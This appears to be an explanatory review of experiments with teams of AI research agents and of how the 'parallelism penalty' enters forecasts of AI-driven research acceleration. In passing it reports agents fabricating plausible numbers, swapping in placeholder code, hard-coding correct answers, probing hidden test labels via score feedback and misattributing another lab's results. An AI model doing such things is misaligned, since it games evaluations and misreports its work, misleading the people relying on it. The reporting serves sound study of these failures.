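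The agents wrote 936 studies and exchanged about 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms they created. That is only about ten messages per agent, so they presumably coordinated mostly through papers and reviews.

In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, often within hours of announcing them. Agents also reported negative results, and only 22.6% of the studies supported their main hypothesis. Once negative results earned the same credit as positive ones, other agents cited them just as often. Reporting failed experiments should reduce duplicated effort, because an agent can avoid repeating one only if it knows that another agent has already tried it.

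The agents also kept a record linking 1.92 million reported numbers to the files they came from. When agents recomputed headline findings from these files, they reproduced every claim they tested. This is good evidence that the agents reported their outputs accurately, but it doesn't show that their experiments measured the right things.

### Reviewers that read and reviewers that run code

In the last week, one laboratory founded a journal with an agent as editor and agents as referees. It handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. Referees that read only the text of a paper caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts. But they made the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation, so their objections were almost no help in judging whether a paper was sound. The editor concluded that such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from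 a hidden one".

Reading the code worked much better. When the referees stopped because the journal had run out of credit, the editor read the code of three waiting submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. One program looked up the answers it was supposed to verify, another gave a model the functions the model was supposed to discover, and the third replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

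The editor's warning prompted another agent to check its own submission. It found that benchmark answers had leaked into the experiment and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

Written criticisms can still be useful if someone tests them. A guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into programs and ran them on the papers' data. Of the 156 major criticisms, 77 (about half) overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. The team had to run the tests to find out which criticisms were decisive.

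Such tests need computing power and someone to write them, and a larger team produces more papers to test. People can't easily take over the work. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave teams of coding agents a short description of a research area and told them to make useful progress without stopping. Within weeks, the agents had written so many notes, papers and proofs that the two researchers expected reviewing them to take at least several months.

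### Misread results and missing ideas

Even a reviewer that runs the code may misunderstand the result. In the community of 936 agents, 552 abstracts reported that an experiment found no significant effect. In 68% of these, the agents treated the result as proof that there was no effect.

Agents are often wrong when they conclude from a null result that a method has no effect. If a new method raises accuracy by two points but an experiment can detect only differences of four or more, the result will probably be null even though the method works. Every agent that trusts a report of no effect may then abandon the method. Agents also mistake technical faults for findings. In one case, they plotted thousands of errors caused by a limit on requests to a model and described the pattern as a "collapse" of self-improvement.

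Ahmad and colleagues compared 202 of the agents' studies with matched human preprints from the same months. Two Gemini models rated the texts on a ten-point scale, with authorship hidden. The agents' studies scored about two points higher for experimental rigour and for keeping claims in line with the evidence. The human papers scored 0.4 points higher for novelty and 0.3 higher for significance.

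The agents' overall lead came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured procedure for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones. The ratings are weak evidence because the Gemini models read only the text. In a separate test, all 21 text-only judges failed a simple check that used text with its words scrambled.

A second comparison covered continual learning, which means teaching a model new tasks without making it forget old ones. Ahmad and colleagues compared 125 agent studies with 166 human papers accepted at major conferences. Of the human papers, 90% introduced something new, such as a method, benchmark or phenomenon, compared with 20% of the agent studies. 76% of the human papers proposed a solution that beat the strongest existing one, compared with 11% of the agent studies. Most agent studies identified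 a problem in a test that the agents had built themselves, but proposed no solution.

This comparison exaggerates the difference, because conferences select papers partly for novelty and the agents' studies went through no such selection. If a conference accepted only the most original quarter of the agents' studies, about 80% of those would introduce something new. If it accepted the quarter with the best solutions, about 44% of those would beat the strongest existing solution. So selection could explain much of the difference in novelty, but less of the difference in solutions.

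The agents also built little on one another's work. When one paper cites a second, which cites a third, the three form a citation chain. These chains should be longer when papers develop earlier findings than when they cite others at random. The agents' chains were no longer than would be expected from random citation.

### Three laboratories that share their papers

Agents can build on earlier papers when they have a score to improve. In *AgentRxiv*, Schmidgall and Moor (2025) set up a preprint server for simulated laboratories, each made up of agents with roles such as PhD student, postdoc and engineer. The laboratories looked for better ways to prompt GPT-4o mini to solve MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. Without their methods, the model solved 70.2%.

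One laboratory wrote 40 papers and reached 78.2%. When it couldn't read its own earlier papers, it levelled off at about 73.8%. Schmidgall and Moor then ran three laboratories at once, each able to read the others' papers as soon as they appeared.

| | One laboratory | Three laboratories sharing papers |
|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy | 78.2% | 79.8% |
| Papers needed to reach 76.2% | 23 | 7 |
| Papers in total | 40 | 120 |
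| Time to finish all papers | 50.6 hours | 64.0 hours |
| Cost | $92 | $280 |

The count of seven papers is probably per laboratory, or about 21 in total. If so, the three laboratories needed about as many papers as the single laboratory to reach 76.2%, but wrote them in parallel. At the average pace, this would have taken about 10 hours instead of 29, which is close to the ideal threefold speed-up. However, they then wrote about 100 more papers to gain another 3.6 points.

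Sharing made less difference to the final accuracy. The three laboratories that shared their work averaged 78.7%, while three that worked separately averaged 77.4%. The difference is about six or seven questions out of 500, which could easily be due to chance. Schmidgall and Moor note that the sharing laboratories sometimes ran similar experiments before they could read about each other's work.

Some of the papers contained invented results. When code failed, the agents' repair tool sometimes replaced the central part of a method with a placeholder, or printed realistic-looking numbers that no experiment had produced. Schmidgall and Moor checked the code and outputs by hand before reporting any accuracy figures. But other laboratories could read a paper immediately, so a false result could influence their work before a person checked it.

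### Do the agents' discoveries work elsewhere?

Agents pursuing a score can also arrive at methods that work only on the kind of data used to develop them. The nine agents that Wen and colleagues tested developed their methods on one set of chat data, where the best method scored 0.97. Anthropic reports that this method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding. The second-best method scored 0.75 on maths but made the coding results worse, because it relied on an ability that the model largely lacked in coding.

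The researchers also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training system. The gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect that this was partly because of how they applied the method, but they also found that the agents tended to exploit peculiarities of the data and models they were given. Some agents worked out hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score.

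A follow-up got better results by scoring each method on several benchmarks. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, used teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs). For all ten, the top method also improved performance on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods selected for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. When agents improved their score on just one benchmark, the gains did not carry over.

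These teams shared a forum and a leaderboard, and they settled on similar methods. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Giving each agent a different direction written by a human researcher did not help, although different starting directions had helped the agents of Wen and colleagues. Teams with more varied ideas also did no better. This may be because the agents first read a survey of existing research, which often led them to a method that already worked fairly well.

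There was some evidence that the agents were missing better options. Chen and colleagues ran two further searches in which a judge rejected any method that was not original enough. The resulting methods matched or beat the usual ones on the scored benchmarks. In a separate test of conversational behaviour, the more original method did much better at reducing power seeking but worse at reducing sycophancy.

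### Sharing and independence

Sharing lets a team reuse a good result, but it can also stop the team from looking for a better one. In controlled trials, Ahmad and colleagues found that agents that could see one another's scores settled on an approach that was leading early instead of exploring others.

An early lead is often partly luck. Suppose method A has a true average score of 70, method B has one of 72, and individual runs have a standard deviation of three points. After one run of each, A will be ahead about 32% of the time. If every agent then switches to A, nobody will run B again and find out that it is better. If agents run each method four times before anyone sees the scores, the chance that A is ahead falls to 17%, and with 16 runs it falls to 3%. Waiting to share scores also gives agents time to develop methods that start badly but improve with work.

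Agents that share nothing can't use what the others have learned. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum from a team working on sycophancy, the improvement fell from 23.3% to 17.1% of the maximum possible. But they ran each version only once, and the intact team in another of their comparisons scored 29.4%, so the difference may not be due to the forum.

Copying is most useful when the team can score solutions reliably, as in the tasks on which Wang and colleagues' agents quickly adopted one another's best solutions. In open-ended research, the apparent leader may just be the agent with the most confident paper, and agents that copy it may be copying an error.

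One compromise is to let agents work alone before they share. Each new agent in Station spends its first 20 rounds without access to the others' papers or messages. *Ask on Demand* (2026) proposes a different compromise, in which agents working on the same task explore independently and request evidence from another agent's records only when they need it.

However, agents don't always know what to ask for. In early trials, Wen and colleagues found that agents did best when the harness copied all findings into each agent's workspace. Agents could come across useful results they would not have known to search for. This suggests a team might do better to delay sharing than to restrict what agents can read once sharing begins.

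In *A Society of Researchers*, Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026) use such delays in a community of about 10,000 agents. A few hundred lead researchers propose projects, three AI judges score the proposals, and the best receive computing power. A person sets the budget and the broad topic but doesn't assign work. The laboratories present their results at occasional conferences, so they have time to test different approaches before everyone sees which is ahead.

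Several laboratories, asked only to improve how language models are trained, studied growing a large model from a smaller trained one. The first to report a gain had not settled whether to count the computing power used to train the small model. Another laboratory rebuilt the experiment from scratch, counted it, and found that the method reached the same quality with about 30% less computing power. Other laboratories that had exchanged no messages also tested the claim, and they did not all agree. The community has since invited proposals to settle the question. If every laboratory had immediately adopted the first result and its code, the disagreement might never have appeared.

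Limiting messages between laboratories is not enough to keep them independent. In one project, an agent looked through the jobs running on the shared computers, mistook another laboratory's experiment for its own earlier work, and reported the results.

Asaria and colleagues have not yet compared their community with a centrally planned team or an unorganised one on the same budget. They cite a smaller test from *Hypothesis Hunting with Evolving Networks of Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Liu, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues, 2025), in which 16 agents that reviewed one another's findings produced more novel and higher-quality work than independent agents on an equal budget.

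## The parallelism penalty in models of research output

Forecasters of AI progress combine losses such as duplicated experiments and misread results into one number, the parallelism penalty λ, and put it into a formula that economists developed for human research. They use a single number because they cannot simulate every such loss in a company with a million agents.

### The research production function

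The economist Charles Jones published the formula in 1995 as part of a theory of economic growth:

g = θ · L^λ · A^(−β)

- A is the level of a technology. For Jones it was the productivity of the whole economy. For AI software it can be the number of AI researchers that a fixed set of chips can run.
- g is the growth rate of A, such as 10% a year.
- L is the amount of research labour, such as the number of researchers.
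- λ (lambda) determines how much growth rises when more people do research at the same time.
- β (beta) determines how much harder further improvements become as A rises.
- θ (theta) is a constant that sets the scale.

Suppose 100 researchers improve a technology by 10% a year, and λ and β are both 0.5. Quadrupling the team to 400 doubles growth to 20% a year. Once the technology is four times as good, the same 400 researchers improve it by only 10% a year.

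If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles growth, and if it is 0, extra researchers add nothing. Economists call a value below 1 "stepping on toes", because researchers working at the same time repeat one another's work and get in one another's way. λ also reflects steps that researchers can't divide among themselves, so it covers serial dependence as well as coordination overhead. A separate parameter, β, accounts for the exhaustion of easy ideas.

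The table shows how much research effort a larger workforce supplies, compared with the original one.

| Researchers | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 2.5 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 100 times | 6.3 | 10 | 16 | 25 |
| 1,000 times | 16 | 32 | 63 | 126 |
| 10,000 times | 40 | 100 | 251 | 631 |

Small differences in λ matter a great deal for large teams. A λ of 0.7 gives twice as much effort as a λ of 0.4 with ten times the researchers, and eight times as much with 1,000 times the researchers.

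The penalty applies to the number of researchers and not to how fast each one thinks, because a researcher who thinks faster has no extra colleagues to wait for or duplicate. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses the same scenario as its interviews, in which 30 AIs replace each human researcher and each thinks 30 times as fast. In a simple version of its model, having 30 times as many researchers makes software progress 2.8 times as fast, while thinking 30 times as fast makes it 5.5 times as fast. Together they give a speed-up of about 15. If the whole 900-fold increase in labour came from extra copies thinking at human speed, the same formula would give only 7.7. (Even the gain from faster thinking is well below 30 because Forethought assumes that half of software progress depends on experiment compute, which stays fixed.)

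### When better software supplies more researchers

In Jones's formula, L and A are separate quantities. Once AIs do all the research, they are linked, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If L = cA, where c depends on the chips, the formula becomes

g = θ · (cA)^λ · A^(−β) = θc^λ · A^(λ−β)

When λ is larger than β, every improvement in the software makes the next one come sooner. When λ is smaller, progress slows down. Economists call the ratio of the two the returns to research:

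r = λ/β

Progress therefore accelerates if r is above 1, stays exponential if r is exactly 1, and slows down if r is below 1.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with AIs that each write one research paper a month. It starts with one AI. Two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. Suppose each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last. Two AIs then need three months to write the next six papers, and four AIs need 4.5 months to write the 18 after that. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, and the formula gives an infinite number of AIs after eight months. In reality, physical limits would slow progress before then.

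In this example λ is 1, since every AI keeps writing a paper a month no matter how many others there are. The value of r is about 0.6 in the case that slows down and 1.7 in the case that accelerates.

### Reading r from history

Economists can estimate r from human research without knowing λ or β. Suppose a technology has been growing at a steady rate while the number of researchers has also grown steadily. For g to stay constant, L^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^β. If g_L is the growth rate of the number of researchers and g_A is the growth rate of the technology, then

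λ · g_L = β · g_A, so r = λ/β = g_A / g_L

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply this to the United States. From 1948 to 2014, productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research input by 5.15%, so r was about 0.27. The same figures fit either a λ of 1 with a β of 3.7 or a λ of 0.5 with a β of 1.8. Erdil and colleagues warn that the shortcut can mislead when growth hasn't been steady and λ is small.

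Software seems to have higher returns than the economy as a whole. The table gives central estimates from Epoch AI, where Erdil and colleagues worked.

| Field | r | What improved |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 | Computing power needed for training |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | Amount of experience needed for training |
| Logic-problem (SAT) solvers | 3.5 | Efficiency of the programs |
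| Linear programming | 1.1 | Efficiency of the programs |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | Computing power needed to play equally well |
| US economy | 0.25 | Productivity |

Researchers disagree about which field is the best guide. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives the most weight to chess, because the developers of the Stockfish chess program kept detailed records of their tests and improvements. For each of the other four software fields, Epoch AI had only an average growth rate and a count of authors. Forethought prefers image recognition because it is closer to modern AI. The chess estimate is below the threshold of 1 and the image-recognition estimate is above it, but neither is precise enough to rule out a true value on the other side. The image-recognition estimate also measures the compute used to train a model, whereas the simple formula requires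 the compute used to run one.

Forethought's own median for AI software, 1.2, depends heavily on judgement. Forethought starts with the 1.4 for image recognition and doubles it, because more efficient training also produces more capable models. It then raises the figure to about 4 to allow for improvements made after the main training run. It lowers this to 3 because experiment compute would no longer grow, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer pick up easy gains on ever larger computers, and to 1.2 because returns probably worsen over time. Most of these adjustments are larger than the gap between 1.2 and 1, so a modest change to one of them could reverse the prediction. Forethought therefore uses a wide range, from 0.4 to 3.6.

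### What λ changes

If history fixes r, a lower λ must come with a lower β. A heavy parallelism penalty then doesn't decide whether progress accelerates, but it has a large effect on speed. Each doubling of the software takes

2^(β−λ) = 2^(λ(1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before. Suppose software takes a year to double before automation, r is 1.4, and automation suddenly multiplies the number of researchers by 1,000. Suppose also that each doubling proceeds at the pace set at its start.

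| λ | Initial speed-up | First doubling | Change in length of each later doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 16 | 23 days | −8% | 165 days |
| 0.5 | 32 | 12 days | −9% | 77 days |
| 0.7 | 126 | 3 days | −13% | 17 days |

Progress accelerates in all three cases, but ten doublings take ten times as long when λ is 0.4 as when it is 0.7. Most of the difference comes from the initial jump. If r were 0.83, as in chess, progress would slow after the jump in all three cases. The times are far too short to be forecasts, because the example assumes that researchers never have to wait for experiments.

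This reasoning depends on AI researchers having the same λ as the human researchers in the historical data. If they don't, the value of r that matters after automation is

r_AI = r_history × λ_AI / λ_human

Suppose r is 1.4 for human researchers, with a λ of 0.5. If copies of a model coordinate worse than people do and have a λ of 0.3, r falls to 0.84 and progress slows down. If they coordinate better and have a λ of 0.7, r rises to 1.96. With Forethought's median r of 1.2, a λ for AIs just one-sixth below the human value would stop progress from accelerating.

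λ could be higher or lower for AI agents than for human researchers, because copies of an agent are more alike than people but also easier to coordinate. Experiments that measure λ for agents therefore matter for both the direction and the speed of progress.

### Where the published values come from

In the historical US data, the number of researchers and the level of technology rose almost in step, with a correlation of 0.974. This makes r easy to estimate but λ hard, because separating λ from β requires periods when the number of researchers and the level of technology moved differently. Erdil and colleagues calculate that 67 years of such data provide only about as much information about λ and β separately as three years would if the two series were unrelated.

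Their best estimate of λ is 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about −0.3 to 2.9, which includes every value that forecasters use and the possibility that researchers have no effect. They also cite a 2020 meta-analysis by Sequeira and Neves, which found fairly strong diminishing returns to extra research inputs. This finding supports a λ below 1 in general, but the meta-analysis covers human research and doesn't give a value for AI laboratories.

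Forecasters have therefore relied mostly on judgement. Forethought uses a λ of 0.6 but isn't aware of good evidence about it. It refers readers to a discussion accompanying a 2023 model by Tom Davidson, one of its researchers. That model used 0.7. The AI Futures Model, which predicts when AI will automate coding and then research, uses about 0.5 for coding labour. Its developers say that only some of the model's settings are based on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

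A simplified version of that model appears in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). METR, which tests the abilities of AI models, calls the model's assumptions "basically educated guesses". Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, lets users change the returns to research investment.

| Source | Exponent | What it applies to | Basis |
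|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's 2023 model | 0.7 | Research effort | No good evidence known to Forethought |
| Forethought | 0.6 | Research effort | Judgement |
| AI Futures Model | About 0.5 | Coding labour | Probably judgement |
| METR | About 0.1 to 0.35 | Labour, with compute held fixed | Educated guesses |
| Erdil and colleagues | 1.33 ± 0.82 | Research input in the US economy | Data, but very imprecise |

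METR's figures seem much more pessimistic than Forethought's mostly because the two define the exponent differently. METR's exponent gives the effect of adding labour while experiment compute stays the same. The equivalent in Forethought's model is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, with a range from 0.15 to 0.6. At 0.3, multiplying labour by 1,000 makes software progress about 8 times as fast, compared with 2 to 11 times for METR's range. The AI Futures Model also combines coding labour with experiment compute after applying the penalty, so 1,000 times as many coders would speed up its research by less than 32 times.

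A large increase in the penalty can delay forecast dates by only a few years. According to *Increased Parallelization Penalty, All Else Equal, Adds 5 Years to Timeline*, an online discussion of Davidson's model, the model's best-guess settings predicted full automation in 2040. Reducing λ from 0.7 to 0.1 delayed this by five years, even though a λ of 0.1 makes 1,000 researchers worth only two. The delay was two years with more aggressive settings and more than five with conservative ones.

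METR similarly found that varying the relative importance of labour hardly changed its forecast date for 99% automation. Compute grows quickly in its model too, so progress continues even when extra labour adds little. But these results cover the period before AI takes over research. The parallelism penalty matters much more afterwards if companies stop adding chips and rely on ever more AI researchers.

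### A limit on how many researchers are useful

All these models keep λ constant however many researchers there are. Trammell objects that a constant λ allows technology to advance arbitrarily fast, given enough researchers. With a λ of 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises effort by 41%, whether from one to two or from a billion to two billion.

In Trammell's robot factory, for example, no number of today's engineers could double productivity in ten minutes, because they would still have to test some improvements before planning others. But under the formula, if 100 engineers could double productivity in a year and λ were 0.5, about 280 billion engineers could do it in ten minutes.

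Amdahl's law shows that treating λ as constant can greatly overestimate the speedup from adding agents. If 90% of a job can be divided, ten agents finish it 5.3 times as fast as one agent, which corresponds to a λ of 0.72. Assuming the same λ for 1,000 agents would predict a speedup of 146 times, but under Amdahl's law the speedup is only 9.9 times.

Trammell therefore adds a parallelisation ceiling, which depends on the available means of dividing, coordinating and combining work. He calls these means parallelisation technology. In his model, either the supply of researchers or the parallelisation technology limits progress, whichever is scarcer. If P is the number of researchers that a field can use at once, the formula becomes roughly

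g = θ · min(L, P)^λ · A^(−β)

If at most 10,000 AI researchers can usefully work in parallel, a company with a million would progress no faster than one with 10,000. Better tools can raise this limit. Trammell mentions Anthropic's agent teams, and Cursor's redesigned harness is another example.

What happens after automation depends on how fast the ceiling rises. Trammell distinguishes three cases, which the last column of the table expresses in terms of the simple formula, assuming an r of 1.4 and research already at the ceiling. Each time the software's efficiency doubles, the chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But further improvements are harder to find, so the company needs about 1.6 times as many useful researchers (2^(1/1.4)) to keep growth constant.

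| How fast parallelisation technology improves | Result | Rise in the ceiling per software doubling |
|---|---|---|
| At least as fast as the supply of researchers | Progress accelerates as in the usual models | 2 times or more |
| More slowly than the supply of researchers, but faster than the technological frontier | Progress still accelerates, but less quickly | Between 1.6 and 2 times |
| Just fast enough to sustain exponential growth | Growth may be faster than before automation, but does not keep accelerating | 1.6 times |

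If the ceiling rose even more slowly than in the last case, growth would decline.

Trammell's argument makes historical estimates of r less informative only when they are above 1. If r is below 1, progress on fixed hardware won't keep accelerating in his model either. If r is above 1, it might or might not, because we can learn little about the ceiling from the past. Trammell thinks parallelisation technology has usually kept ahead of the number of human researchers, so a shortage of researchers was the main constraint. A sudden increase in AI researchers could make the ceiling the main constraint for the first time.

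He still expects that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion, and he doesn't claim that the ceiling will necessarily delay it. One reason is that switching from human to AI researchers could raise the ceiling by a large amount once. If progress is already very fast, however, that rise may not help for long. In the earlier example with a λ of 0.5, the number of AI researchers would grow about a thousandfold in 77 days. Even if the ceiling started a thousand times higher than their number, they would reach it in about that time unless better coordination kept raising it.

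AI researchers could work on coordination themselves, but Trammell points out that this is a research problem like any other, with steps that must happen in order. It would also need researchers and computing power that other projects could use.

Progress could also speed up without more researchers. Trammell notes that each AI could become more intelligent, and in particular better at choosing which experiments to run, much faster than people can. A team that picks the right experiment on the second try instead of the tenth has fewer steps to do in sequence, which adding copies can't achieve once the ceiling is reached. The AI Futures Model treats this ability, which its developers call "research taste", separately from the amount of coding labour. The ceiling on numbers would therefore matter less if AI companies gained better researchers rather than mainly more of them.

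## Estimating the penalty from multi-agent experiments

Historical data on human researchers say very little about λ, but experiments with AI agents could measure it, because researchers can change the number of agents and keep everything else the same. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a research problem with a reliable score, one model and one harness.
2. Let one agent work on the problem for a long time, and record its best score as it goes. This gives a reference curve.
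3. Give teams of different sizes the same problem for the same, shorter period.
4. Use the reference curve to find how long the single agent took to reach each team's score. Divide that time by the team's working time to get the team's effort, E.

If four agents achieve in one day what a single agent achieves in three, their effort is 3. Since E = N^λ,

λ = log E / log N

which here is log 3 / log 4, or about 0.79.

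Comparing each team with a single agent cancels out the other reason progress slows, which is that improvements become harder to find. With N agents, the research production function can be written as

dA/dt = θ · N^λ · A^(1−β)

and its solution, starting from a level A₀, is

A^β = A₀^β + βθ · N^λ · t

The level reached depends on the number of agents N and the time t only through the product N^λ · t. N agents working for time t therefore reach the same level as one agent working N^λ times as long, whatever the value of β.

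Raw scores can't replace this conversion. Suppose one agent raises a model's accuracy from 60% to 70% in a day, and four agents raise it to 75% in the same time. If the single agent would have needed four days to reach 75%, the team lost nothing by working in parallel and λ is 1. Comparing raw gains would instead give a λ of 0.29, because the team gained only 1.5 times as much. Raw scores also depend on the choice of units. Going from 90% to 95% accuracy is a small rise in right answers but halves the number of wrong ones. The conversion gives the same effort either way, because it depends only on when the single agent reached the same score.

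### Ord's estimate

Toby Ord's "Swarm Scaling" (2026), which Clark quotes, makes this kind of comparison. Its four agents needed twice the tokens of one, so in theory they could finish in half the time. Their effort is therefore 2, and

4^λ = 2, so λ = 0.5

Ord estimates more broadly that ten times as many agents count for 3 to 5 times the effort, which means a λ of about 0.5 to 0.7. The shortfall grows with team size. At those rates, 1,000 agents would count for between 27 (3³) and 125 (5³) times the effort of one.

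The range for λ is close to the 0.5 to 0.7 that several forecasters already assume. Ord had hoped to find a lower value, which would have made an intelligence explosion (runaway progress as AI improves AI) less likely. If AI agents lose about as much by working in parallel as people do, the returns to research estimated from human history also apply to them.

However, the range is wide enough to change the forecast. With Forethought's r of 1.2 and λ of 0.6 for people, progress would slow down if the agents' λ were at the bottom of Ord's range (0.48) and speed up if it were at the top. The λ for wall-clock time could also be below Ord's range, because token counts don't include time spent waiting.

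### Trammell's proposed experiment

Trammell suggests an experiment on NanoGPT, a small language model that researchers use to test training methods. Increasingly large groups of agents would each get the same amount of time to make its training more efficient. Researchers would look for the group size beyond which additional agents mostly duplicate work or add coordination overhead, then improve the harness and see how much that size changes. They could use the results to estimate both λ and how easily better coordination raises the parallelisation ceiling.

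The fixed period helps separate parallel losses from the growing difficulty of progress. In historical data, large groups of researchers usually come later, when the easy ideas are gone, whereas every team in the experiment starts from the same program. A larger team still uses up the easy improvements sooner, but the reference curve accounts for this, because a single agent has also used them up by the time it reaches the same score.

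NanoGPT has the advantage of an automatic score and a long record of human results. In a public contest, the speedrun, people compete to train the model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. A history of the contest by METR (2026) attributes a 6.7-fold speedup to ideas imported from elsewhere, 3.0-fold to adapted ideas and 1.6-fold to newly invented ones, which multiply to a total of about 31-fold.

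This history makes the starting point important. Agents that start from the original program could make much of the progress by recalling published ideas, and one agent may recall them nearly as well as a hundred can. The measured λ would then be misleadingly low.

Agents that start from the current record have to find something new, but the gains are small and take a lot of compute. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes agents that spent two weeks trying to reduce the number of training steps. After about 10,000 runs and 14,000 hours on H200 chips, the best agent needed 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human baseline of 2,990. Researchers would probably have to run each team size several times to tell a team that gains 2% from one that gains 3%.

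The reference curve would also take a long time to produce. To match what 64 agents do in one day, a single agent needs eight days if λ is 0.5 and 64 days if λ is 1. It may also get stuck and never match them.

When no single agent can match a team's score, researchers could instead estimate how much human effort would match it. METR (2026) estimates that each further 1% improvement in the speedrun costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. METR wants to find the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become more cost-effective than AI agents, but the same data could be used to convert a team's score into human effort. Many people worked on the speedrun at once, though, so the result would include whatever effort they lost by working in parallel.

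### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. Teams of four different sizes each spend a day trying to reduce a small model's training time, and a single agent continues for ten days to provide the reference curve.

| Agents | Reduction in training time after one day | Time one agent needs to match it | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 1.0 day | 1.0 |
| 4 | 6.0% | 2.2 days | 2.2 |
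| 16 | 7.5% | 4.0 days | 4.0 |
| 64 | 9.0% | 8.5 days | 8.5 |

Taking logarithms of E = N^λ gives

log E = λ · log N

On logarithmic axes, where equal distances represent equal multiples, the results should therefore lie close to a straight line with slope λ. The line must pass through an effort of 1 for one agent, so the slope that fits best is

λ = Σ(log N · log E) / Σ(log N)²

In base 4, log N is 0, 1, 2 and 3, and log E is 0, 0.57, 1 and 1.54. This gives a λ of 7.2/14, or 0.51. Using the raw reductions instead would give a λ of only about 0.2, since 64 agents cut training time by 2.25 times as much as one agent did.

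If only 16 agents could usefully work at once, the team of 64 would do no better than the team of 16, and its effort would be 4.0 instead of 8.5. The table shows how this changes the slope between neighbouring team sizes.

| Increase in agents | Slope without a ceiling | Slope with a ceiling at 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 4 to 16 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 16 to 64 | 0.54 | 0 |

With a ceiling, the line rises and then flattens. A straight line fitted to all four results would hide this. Its slope of 0.40 would predict that 4,096 agents are worth 27, when they are worth only 4.

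If extra agents also get in one another's way, performance starts to fall as more are added. NTT Research's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* describes an experiment in which performance rose from four agents to a peak at 16, flattened at 32 and declined through 64 and 128. Tests of teams of up to 16 would have missed the decline. The best team size was specific to that task, model and way of communicating.

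### Experiments on machine-learning research

In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) ran 1, 2, 4 and 8 agents on 30 machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle, giving each agent its own chip. The score is a percentile rank, so 60 means beating about 60% of the other entries on the competition's leaderboard. The agents did not message one another directly, but they built on solutions from a shared database.

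One agent scored 41.3 after 3 hours, 56.8 after 24 and 63.5 after 72. Assuming that the score rises by a constant amount per doubling of working time between one measurement and the next, these scores give a rough reference curve. The table uses this curve to convert the scores of larger teams into the time one agent would need to reach them.

| Team | Team's working time | Score | Time one agent needs | λ |
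|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 agents, sharing solutions | 3 h | 56.9 | About 24 h | 1.5 |
| 8 agents, sharing solutions | 3 h | 59.9 | About 40 h | 1.2 |
| 8 agents, not sharing | 3 h | 54.7 | About 18 h | 0.9 |
| 8 agents, not sharing | 24 h | 64.0 | Just over 72 h | 0.5–0.6 |

A λ above 1 means that four agents were worth more than four times one agent. This shouldn't happen if the single agent uses its time well, because it could do the four agents' work in turn and keep separate notes for each. The high values suggest that the single agent used its long run badly. Hambardzumyan and colleagues think it got stuck near one solution, whereas eight agents began by building a more varied collection of solutions. Chance may also have contributed, since moving the four-agent team's score by one standard error in either direction gives a λ from 1.2 to 1.9.

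The agents that did not share also started each solution from scratch, without their own earlier work. They scored well at first but levelled off, so their λ fell as the run went on.

Going from four sharing agents to eight made little difference. After 24 hours, four agents scored 71.2 and eight scored 71.8. After 72 hours, the scores were 76.5 and 76.0. The same experiment gives a λ above 1 for teams of up to four and close to 0 for the next doubling. Neither value is a sensible basis for predicting what 1,000 agents could do.

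*AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) compared a team of nine agents with Autoresearch, which uses a single agent. Both worked on nanochat, a program for training a small chat model. In Autoresearch, the agent repeatedly changes the program and tests it in a five-minute training run. The nine agents split into groups that worked on the model's architecture, the training schedule and the optimiser (the rule for updating the weights), and they criticised one another's proposals before running them. The team needed 34 experiments to reach the same performance that the single agent reached after 65.

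If both sides had run these experiments one after another on one chip, and the experiments had taken nearly all the time, the nine agents would have been 1.9 times as fast. That gives a λ of about 0.3 for adding agents without adding experiment compute, which is comparable with METR's range of 0.1 to 0.35 but not with Forethought's λ of 0.6. The agreement with METR's range may be a coincidence, since the two sides also used different harnesses and the team used more tokens.

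Gao and colleagues then started both the team of agents and the single agent from a program the team had already improved. The team found seven further improvements in 93 experiments, while the single agent found none in 100 and never proposed the first change the team found. The team's effort relative to the single agent's can't be calculated here, because the single agent never matched the team's score.

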